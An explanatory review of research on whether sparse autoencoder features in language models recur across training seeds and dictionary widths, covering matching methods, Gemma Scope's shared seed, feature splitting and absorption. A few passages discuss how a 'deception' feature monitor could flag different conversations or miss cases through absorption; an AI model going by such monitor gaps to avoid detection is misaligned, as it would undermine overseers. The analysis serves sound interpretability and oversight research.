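# Do the safety features found by sparse autoencoders persist across training seeds and dictionary sizes?

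## What a sparse autoencoder is and how two of them are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the rule for when it switches on, is a feature. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output. Many features respond to things people can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. In several language models, researchers have also identified features that they labelled "deception", "refusal" or "toxic persona".

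These features matter for AI safety because an overseer could watch them while a model runs, or switch them off. Some people initially hoped to list every feature in a model and so check that it would never lie. That hope assumed that a model has one correct list of features, which any SAE would find. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this assumption and found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B had a close counterpart in a second SAE, although the two differed only in their random starting weights. So a "deception" feature could be part of the model, or it could be an accident of one training run.

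### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has one vector per token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early model that many SAE studies use, each activation is a list of 768 numbers.

Reading such a list one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes one suspected cause, superposition, in which the model gives each concept its own direction, a mixture of many neurons, and so fits in more concepts than it has neurons. The small artificial networks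 in *Toy Models of Superposition* did this when each concept was rare in the data. Superposition causes interference between concepts, because more than 768 directions in a space of 768 dimensions cannot all be at right angles.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe an example with one on-off neuron and four concepts. Only one concept is present at a time, and each is followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two concepts even without superposition.

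### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Write h for an activation of d numbers. The SAE has an encoder, which turns h into a much longer list z of F numbers, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is one feature's activation on that token. The matching column of D is the feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. The matching row of E determines which inputs activate the feature. F is the dictionary size, or width.

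In the basic version, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant α, and it penalises the SAE for using many features at once. When F is much larger than d, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same h, and the penalty narrows the choice by favouring combinations that use few features.

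Researchers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could double a direction's length and halve its activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### The choices behind one SAE

The function σ is the choice that gives an SAE its architecture. Three versions recur in the literature:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty replaces negative values with zero and relies on the α term above to push small positive values down. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a larger α gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction.
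- TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same count across a whole batch of tokens.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Values above the threshold pass unchanged and everything else becomes zero.

Whoever trains an SAE also chooses the model, the layer and the place within the layer, often the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to) or the output of a feedforward block. They also choose the training text and its amount, the SAE's width, and the level of sparsity, set through α or k. These choices can vary enormously even for the same layer. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one run with 4,096 features.

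Finally, the seed fixes the random starting weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it also determines which data samples the SAE sees. Paulo and Belrose instead kept the data and its order identical across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but warn that a shared data order probably makes two SAEs easier to match. Agreement between seeds under that design could well overestimate the agreement two unrelated teams would get.

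### How features get their labels

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To describe a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. Shu and colleagues call this input-based explanation. The output-based alternative is to multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's output vocabulary matrix and list the words that the feature makes most likely. The two methods can describe the same feature quite differently, because the text that triggers a feature may not resemble the words it promotes.

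Researchers then score the label. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and a set of passages and has to pick out the passages on which the feature fires. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, and the labels for their SAEs with 32,768 features averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A feature can get a high detection score by tracking a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the features still got high detection scores. A label such as "deception" therefore describes which passages activate one feature of one SAE. It does not establish that another SAE would contain the feature, or that the model uses it when it deceives.

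### Why the solution need not be unique

Suppose some activations lie in a plane, spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has four features pointing east, north, west and south. Each feature's activation is the component of the input along its direction, with negative values set to zero. A point 30 degrees north of east activates the east feature at 0.87, the north feature at 0.50 and the other two at zero. Multiplying each feature's direction by its activation and adding the results rebuilds the point exactly.

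If we turn all four directions by 20 degrees, the same point lies 10 degrees from the turned east feature. The activations become 0.98 and 0.17, and the reconstruction is again exact. The sum of activations drops from 1.37 to 1.16 for this point but rises for others, and its average around the circle is 1.27 whatever the rotation. Both terms of the loss are therefore the same at every angle. More data or a better optimiser would not favour one rotation over another, so the result depends on the starting weights, which the seed sets. The rotation does change what each feature responds to. The original east feature is active on the half circle centred on east, and the turned one is active on a half circle shifted by 20 degrees. Someone labelling the two features from the passages that activate them most might write different descriptions.

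It is unclear how often real activations look like this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday example in three models and, judging by its title, rejects the circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that an SAE can cover such a surface with many equally valid sets of local directions, so some of the instability between runs is to be expected.

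Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to a shared plane, and trained TopK SAEs on them from several seeds. The generic directions reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane each had only about a one in four chance of reappearing, although the plane as a whole was partly recoverable. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but they caution that it does not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

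Two SAEs can also differ because the SAE loss is not convex, so training can settle into many different local optima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they found to this. Unlike the rotations of the circle, local optima can differ in quality, and when they do, better training could in principle help.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

An SAE's features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 4,312 of one SAE has no connection to feature 4,312 of another. Any comparison of two SAEs must therefore start by deciding which features to compare. The standard measure is the cosine similarity of two features' decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

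The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, matches each feature in the first SAE to the feature in the second with the highest cosine. Several features can then share the same partner. One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine. For example, suppose feature A1 in the first SAE has cosine 0.9 with B1 and 0.2 with B2 in the second, and A2 has 0.75 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Nearest neighbour matches both A1 and A2 to B1, which counts as two good matches. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, whose cosine of 0.3 is too low to count as a match.

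The choice between the two rules seldom matters for SAEs of equal width. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the matched sets overlapped by about 98%, and Paulo and Belrose also saw little difference. The choice matters more when the widths differ, because one-to-one matching must leave some of the larger SAE's features without partners, and one broad feature in a small SAE may correspond to several narrow ones in a large SAE, which is called feature splitting.

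Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This threshold is much stricter in 768 dimensions than in two, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.036, and even the best of 32,768 random directions typically reaches only about 0.15. Trained directions might cluster in a way that makes accidental matches easier, so Lim and colleagues rotated one whole SAE at random, which preserves its clusters but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation.

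So a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, but it can still be loose, because less than half of a direction's squared length lies along a partner at that angle. However far the four directions on the circle turn, each stays within 45 degrees of an old one, a cosine of at least 0.71, so all four features always count as matched. The result can be different when the activations are spread over a sphere, with six features along the positive and negative axes. Turning the three axes to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) leaves every feature with a best cosine of 0.67, so all six count as unmatched even though both SAEs rebuild every activation perfectly.

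The exact cut-off therefore affects the headline number. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share falls as the threshold rises for every architecture they tried, although the ranking of the architectures stays put. The definition of a match matters too:

- Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if the encoder rows and the decoder directions lead to the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. The rest are orphans.
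- Gerasimov and colleagues, like Lim and colleagues, look at decoder directions alone and take the nearest neighbour.
- *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the strict count next to two looser measures, the average best cosine and the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so that two opposite directions would count as alike even though adding one amounts to subtracting the other.

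An orphan can still be a good feature. One in Paulo and Belrose's comparison responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10.

### Three senses in which a feature can persist

Matching by decoder direction tests only whether a second SAE contains a feature that points the same way. Two features that match can still fire on different text, and removing them can change the model in different ways.

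In an extreme demonstration, Li (2026, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*) copied SAEs trained on vision models and shuffled the encoder rows among the features while leaving the decoder directions in place. Each feature's decoder direction still had a cosine of 1 with its copy's, but the copy responded to different parts of an image. Li then ablated the features, which means subtracting their contributions and running the rest of the model. Ablating the copy did not reproduce the effect of ablating the original in any of 640 pairs.

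The damage there was deliberate, and features that match naturally do better. Lim and colleagues compared activations on held-out text for the stable features of SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had 0.03 or less. Features with the same direction therefore mostly had the same activations. Lim and colleagues note that they did not intervene on the model, so the features' causal role remains open.

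Li's formula shows how direction and activation combine. Let c be the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine of the two features' activations across many tokens, and r the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The mismatch between what the two features add to the layer, as a fraction of what the first one adds, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

The mismatch is zero only if all three quantities equal 1. Li counts a pair as equivalent if its mismatch is 0.25 or below. Two features with identical activations and a decoder cosine of 0.7 have a mismatch of 0.6, and rescaling the second feature cannot bring it below 0.51. So a pair can pass the usual matching threshold and still have a mismatch far above Li's limit. The algebra holds for any SAE with directions of length one, but Li tested only vision models.

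A feature's effect on the model's output also depends on later layers, which transform whatever the feature adds. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. Few features pushed those scores in a consistent direction. Some had a clear label and a real causal effect but still could not be used reliably for steering, which means adding to a feature to change the model's behaviour. If a feature's effect varies this much between prompts, a comparison between two SAEs has to use the same prompts for both, and more than one.

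Which property of a feature has to persist depends on what someone means by "this model has a deception feature". If they mean that deception occupies a particular direction in the model, that direction should turn up in other SAEs. Otherwise, it may be one arbitrary rotation among many. For a monitor that raises an alarm when the feature fires, the activations have to persist. If the original feature fires on false statements by the model and its match in a second SAE fires on fiction about liars, the two monitors would flag different conversations. If the claim is that the feature makes the model deceive, removing or amplifying its counterpart should change the model's behaviour in the same way. The model may still represent deception even if a "deception" feature fails to reappear, because a second SAE may have divided the same region of activation space differently.

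## Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed.

### What counted as shared

The Hungarian algorithm matched the features of each pair of SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity with that partner was at least 0.7 in both.

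The cosines of the matched pairs fell into two clusters, one high and one low, which suggests that most features either have a real counterpart or have none. In an earlier blog post on the experiment, EleutherAI explains that 0.7 was chosen as the threshold because it excludes over 99% of the features to which the two matchings assign different partners. Where both matchings assigned the same partner, the average cosine was 0.72, so a fair number of those pairs must also fall below the threshold.

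By this definition, two SAEs on Pythia shared 42% of their features. The blog post gave 53%, apparently for the same model, layer, width and number of tokens. So the exact percentage is less certain than the finding that around half of the features had no counterpart. The 30% for Llama 3 8B came from SAEs with about 131,000 features, so some 92,000 features in each had no counterpart in the other.

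A looser test drops the cosine requirement, so a feature passes if both matchings pair it with the same partner. EleutherAI found that more than 30% of features still failed this test when the Pythia SAEs had 131,000 features.

### Nine seeds

A feature missing from one SAE might still turn up in another, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

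If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in each new SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, far fewer than the observed 35%. So some features must be much more reproducible than others. Gerasimov and colleagues later measured this as each feature's reappearance probability. If 35% of features never reappear, the remaining 65% must reappear about 65% of the time on average to give an overall average of 42%.

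About 103,000 features, or 35% of the total across the nine SAEs, occur in only one SAE. That is over three times the width of a single SAE. Training more seeds would lower this percentage, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose fitted a power law to the decline and found that it fit significantly better with a constant added, which would mean that some features have no counterpart however many SAEs are trained. This conclusion is extrapolated from nine seeds. It also depends on the matching threshold, because a feature whose closest match in each of the other eight SAEs has a cosine similarity of 0.69 counts as absent from all of them.

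### Which features lacked a counterpart

Features that recur across seeds differ from those that don't partly in how often they fire. Paulo and Belrose counted activations over 10 million tokens and found that the most active features had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, while the least active had none. This is not surprising, since rare features get few training examples. Between these extremes, however, firing frequency tended to fall as the match got better, and many orphans fired more often than the features found in all nine SAEs.

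Some of these frequent orphans may have no simple meaning. EleutherAI's blog post reported that the features with the worst labels fired most often and also tended to match poorly between seeds. It was unclear whether the labelling method had failed or the features had no simple description.

Features found in more of the SAEs had better labels on average, but a significant fraction of the features found in only one SAE also had labels that scored well. One orphan responds to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, such as disclaimers and court documents, and its label scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responds to punctuation marks and short connecting words, and its label scored 0.46. The alignment between the two is only 0.27. In a pair with an alignment of 0.75, both features respond to percent signs, and their labels scored 0.95 and 0.97.

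The contrast in the legal example is partly due to how Paulo and Belrose chose it. Among pairs below the threshold, they picked those with the highest score in the first SAE and the lowest in the second. The example shows that well-labelled orphans exist, but not that they are common.

The lack of a match also doesn't prove that the second SAE had no features for legal text. The one-to-one matching may have paired the legal feature's closest neighbour with another feature, or the second SAE may divide legal text among several features. All three of the unmatched examples that Paulo and Belrose print involve legal text, so perhaps the two SAEs divided that part of the data differently.

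A good label is weak evidence that a feature is real, as the SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights showed. For this reason, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, 2026) recommends routine comparisons with randomised models. A well-labelled orphan therefore may not be a real feature that the second SAE missed.

### What changed the overlap

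Paulo and Belrose also varied how they trained the SAEs on Pythia. SAEs that were wider or used more features per token (a larger k) shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. Longer training raised the fraction. It was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, SAEs on the feedforward output shared a larger fraction than SAEs on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not.

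The drop from 42% on Pythia to 30% on Llama is harder to interpret because the model, the width and the training text all changed at once. The drop may have little to do with the language model's size.

These patterns count against one explanation, feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" stays off for the word "lion" because a narrower feature already covers that word. Different seeds could lead to different absorptions, and in the blog post EleutherAI took the frequent orphans as evidence of this. But longer training increases absorption, and it also improved the overlap between seeds, so in the published version Paulo and Belrose conclude that absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they caution that the available test had mostly been used on the residual stream and may not work well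 on feedforward outputs.

The amount of training data had a large effect on Gemma-2-2B as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same strict definition to compare SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens:

| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
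| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner. With 5 million tokens it was modestly worse than the reference, and with 25 million it was generally very close. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well while sharing few features, so a good reconstruction score is not evidence that an SAE's features would recur.

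### Why earlier studies found over 90%

Earlier studies had suggested that SAEs were much more stable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of equal width on GPT-2 small and found that 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* also reported that ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite both studies for an overlap of over 90%, and note that the earlier SAEs had fewer features than their own and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

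The first of these is not very convincing. The SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* started with 46,080 features, more than the 32,768 on Pythia, although only about 26,000 were still active after training in the main example. Leask and colleagues used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

There is better evidence that architecture affects overlap between seeds, because Paulo and Belrose tested it directly. On GPT-2, standard ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. The difference remained when they controlled for sparsity. The ReLU SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues also matched their reference more often than the BatchTopK SAEs did.

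The studies also matched features differently. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match, which can only lower the number of matches. The 94% and 42% figures are therefore not quite comparable, even though encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in the Pythia SAEs.

Data order cannot explain why features matched more closely across seeds in the ordinary ReLU SAEs than in the TopK SAEs. In the end-to-end study, the seed changed both the text samples and the starting weights of the ReLU SAEs, which should have made matches harder to find. The TopK SAEs' features matched less closely even though every seed used identical data.

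The end-to-end study also compares training objectives on the same layer of one model. Its main alternative to ordinary training requires only that the language model's output stay the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The SAE is not trained to reconstruct the activations at its own layer. SAEs trained this way had quite different features from one seed to the next. When the objective also included reconstructing the activations of later layers, the features became similar across seeds again. The training objective alone can therefore determine whether an SAE's features recur across seeds.

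EleutherAI notes that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty optimise less aggressively for sparsity, and that they fell out of favour for this reason. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that everyone should go back to ReLU. However, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that consistency deserves more weight in such trade-offs.

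### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Many researchers download SAEs instead of training their own. A popular source is *Gemma Scope*, released by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that all of these SAEs started from the same random seed, so the collection can't be used to test whether a feature recurs across seeds.

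Lieberum and colleagues filled each decoder matrix with random directions and copied its transpose into the encoder. With the same seed and matrix shape, feature 4,312 should start with the same direction in every SAE. Two SAEs trained on similar activations are then likely to learn similar directions for that feature, even if a different start would have led to a different result. In the earlier circle example, nothing would push apart two SAEs that started at the same angle, so their features would match perfectly even though the angle was arbitrary.

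Some Gemma Scope training runs went faster than others, so they did not all get the same data in the same order. This does not remove the problem, because their starting weights were still the same.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think their positive results likely depend on the SAEs' shared seed. Some of the agreement could still be real, since each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers have much in common. Repeating the comparison with independent seeds would show how much of it is real.

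Comparing feature numbers is a quick check for this problem. If two SAEs are independent, on average only one matched pair in the entire dictionary should have the same number in both. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same number (2782 and 1507), compared with none of the five that Paulo and Belrose print. With at least 16,384 features per SAE, two such pairs out of three are extremely unlikely to be chance. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared probably started from the same weights, in which case the percentages in the table above may overstate what independent runs would achieve.

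In the same study, with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but only 2% of the features met the strict definition. A shared start might also explain this gap. If each feature keeps some of its starting direction, its copy in the other SAE can remain the best available match long after the two have moved apart.

### A useful decomposition or a list?

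Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are useful in practice for decomposing activations but are not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. Part of this conclusion follows from their data. For example, if the model uses the orphan that responds to legal language and the second SAE has nothing equivalent, the second SAE's list is incomplete. If the model doesn't use that feature, the first SAE's list contains an entry that doesn't belong there. If both SAEs capture the same legal information but divide it differently, more than one list is possible. In each case, at least one SAE failed to find the single correct list that people had hoped for, and someone who has trained only one SAE cannot tell which of its features are affected.

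The model could still have a single set of features, and TopK SAEs might just be bad at finding it. ReLU SAEs overlap more across seeds, so another method might recover the same features every time. The instability may also be less serious than it looks, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features cluster in subspaces that do recur.

The evidence here consists of weights, firing rates and labels. It can't establish that the model relies on the shared features or ignores the orphans, because those are causal claims. Paulo and Belrose also assume that two matched features stand for the same concept. The labels of well-matched pairs support this assumption, but they don't show whether both features affect the model's behaviour in the same way.

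Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima, but a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues shows why the overlap figures cannot settle the cause. The theorem gives conditions under which an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it, as the total amount of data grows. It requires a common objective, representative samples, training that gets close to the best solution, and a single best set of features. Local optima keep training from getting close to the best solution, and the circle has more than one best set of features. Either problem would lower the overlap.

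In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose also wrote that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Their comparison of widths supports this for a fixed amount of training, 8 billion tokens per SAE. But a wider SAE has more features to learn from those tokens, and longer training raises the overlap, so undertraining may explain part of the decline in overlap. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest SAEs, with about a million features, on four times as many tokens as their narrowest. A fair test of width would need to increase training similarly. It would also need a matching method that uses less time and memory, because EleutherAI reports that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory for 131,000 features. Its running time grows with the cube of the width, so a million features would take about 170 days.

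## What changes when the dictionary grows

Experiments on GPT-2, Gemma and Claude show that wider SAEs learn additional concepts, but that some features found in narrower SAEs also split, merge with others or stop activating on some of their inputs. A "deception" feature found at one width may therefore not exist in the same form at every larger width.

### Splitting and new features

Leask and colleagues cite an early example of feature splitting, in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three features in a larger SAE. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

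Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features for words starting with L in a Gemma Scope SAE, one for the capital and one for the small letter. Anyone who needs to detect the letter can easily use both. Splitting is more of a problem when the SAE no longer has a feature for the general concept. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of an SAE with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, although punctuation may be the concept the language model uses.

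The narrow features may not correspond to anything in the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on artificial data with two true features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The data had no finer structure, so splitting alone is not evidence that a model distinguishes the narrower concepts.

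Other features in a wide SAE have no predecessor in a narrow one. In GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure". The closest features in an SAE half as wide had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

### Composition: colours and shapes

A wide SAE can also merge concepts that a narrow one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes as six directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction.

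A small SAE can learn six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. Each coloured shape activates two of them at 1, for a total of 2. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination. Its "blue square" feature points halfway between "blue" and "square". Since decoder directions have length one, this feature must activate at √2, about 1.41, to reconstruct the input. Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 29% lower for the nine-feature SAE. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature would free one of the k places for another feature.

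Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the model treats colour and shape as independent. The merged SAE no longer has a "blue" feature. If the objects also came in three sizes, the choice would be between nine features with three active and 27 features with one active. As the number of properties grows, composition saves more active features, but the total number of features it needs grows quickly, so a wide SAE has more room for it.

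The usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, handles these combinations badly. The "blue square" direction has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with both "blue" and "square", so it narrowly matches both. A direction that blends colour, shape and size equally has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each part, so it would count as new even though the smaller SAE already had all three parts. If the "blue" part of a blend is twice as long as the "square" part, the cosines are 0.89 and 0.45, and the feature looks like a narrower version of "blue" alone.

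### Absorption

With absorption, a broad feature remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs that fit it. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own feature.

In one test, the model named the first letter of a word, and the measure was how far the correct letter's score exceeded the average score of the other letters. Shi and colleagues report that ablating the "short" feature reduced this margin by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" feature had been supplying the information about the first letter.

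That component is easy to overlook because the "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for S, about a fifth of the broad feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along that direction. A comparison of directions with a threshold of 0.7 would not match the feature to S.

The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", at right angles and of length one. The activation for "short" is s + t. With one feature for each direction, both fire at 1 and the penalty is 2. Now tilt the narrow feature towards t + δs, where δ is the fraction of s that it absorbs, and lower the broad feature's activation on "short" to 1 − δ. The two contributions still add up to s + t, and the penalty is

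(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty falls continuously as δ rises, from 2 at the correct solution (δ = 0) to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at full absorption (δ = 1). Training can therefore move from the correct solution to full absorption without passing through a solution with a higher penalty. Shi and colleagues give a similar calculation but caution that it covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would have absorption. In artificial data with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature fired only together with another.

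The broad feature in this calculation keeps its direction exactly. If a second SAE had the same feature without the gap, the two features would have a cosine of 1, but only the second would fire on "short". If the broad feature always fires at 1, Li's formula for the mismatch between two features gives the share of tokens it has lost. The mismatch exceeds Li's limit of 0.25 once narrower features have absorbed more than a quarter of the broad feature's tokens.

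Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. They think their measure probably underestimates the rate, because it leaves out cases in which the broad feature fires weakly or several narrow ones share the work. But the measure depends on thresholds set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that its false-positive rate has not been estimated. The test covers only first letters, and in Gemma-2-2B it stops working after layer 17, where the information has moved to another token. It is therefore unknown how often absorption affects features such as "deception". Absorption would matter a lot for a monitor, because the examples that activate the feature most would look fine even if it failed to fire on others that it should detect.

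In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for a related effect in ordinary phrases. If features worked like the six colours and shapes, "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should keep its usual features and perhaps gain some for yellow. They built 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which features were active on the noun. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features active without them.

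Absorption could explain some of this loss, but the losses were broadly similar in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun in earlier layers and were now close to zero. The model may also represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, so the SAE may not cause all of the change.

Narrow SAEs distort features too. Shi and colleagues describe hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges concepts that often occur together because this reduces its reconstruction error. Choosing a small dictionary to avoid absorption can therefore produce mixed features.

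### Stitching features from a larger SAE into a smaller one

Leask and colleagues studied how much of what a larger SAE learns is already in a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. They moved features between pairs of SAEs, a method they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error.

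They first took the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features and added its features to the one with 768, one at a time. A feature that carries missing information should reduce the error. One that repeats existing information should increase it, because the combined SAE then adds the same thing twice. The highest cosine between the added feature and any feature already there predicted the result fairly well. Below about 0.7, additions tended to help, and above it they tended to hurt. This gave Leask and colleagues two groups:

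- Novel features have no cosine of 0.7 or more with any feature in the smaller SAE. They can simply be additions.
- Reconstruction features have at least one such cosine. To insert them without counting information twice, Leask and colleagues removed the similar features from the smaller SAE at the same time.

For these swaps, they linked every pair of features whose cosine similarity was above the threshold and exchanged each linked group as a whole. A group with one old feature and two new ones suggests that the old feature split. They also found new features linked to several old ones, which suggests composition. For example, a "blue square" feature would be linked to "blue" and "square".

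Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were novel. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's squared error is 18% lower than the smaller one's (2.22 versus 2.72), so the novel features account for roughly half of the improvement. This means the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether. For example, on text where the "make sure" feature fires, the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher than elsewhere, and the smaller SAE's was 0.59 higher.

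The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. Their effect on the error is less clear, because Leask and colleagues report that swapping lowered it on average but that individual swaps generally raised it. Both could be true if a few swaps lowered it a lot. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 to 12,288 features by adding novel features and then swapping the rest, and the same procedure worked between the two Gemma SAEs.

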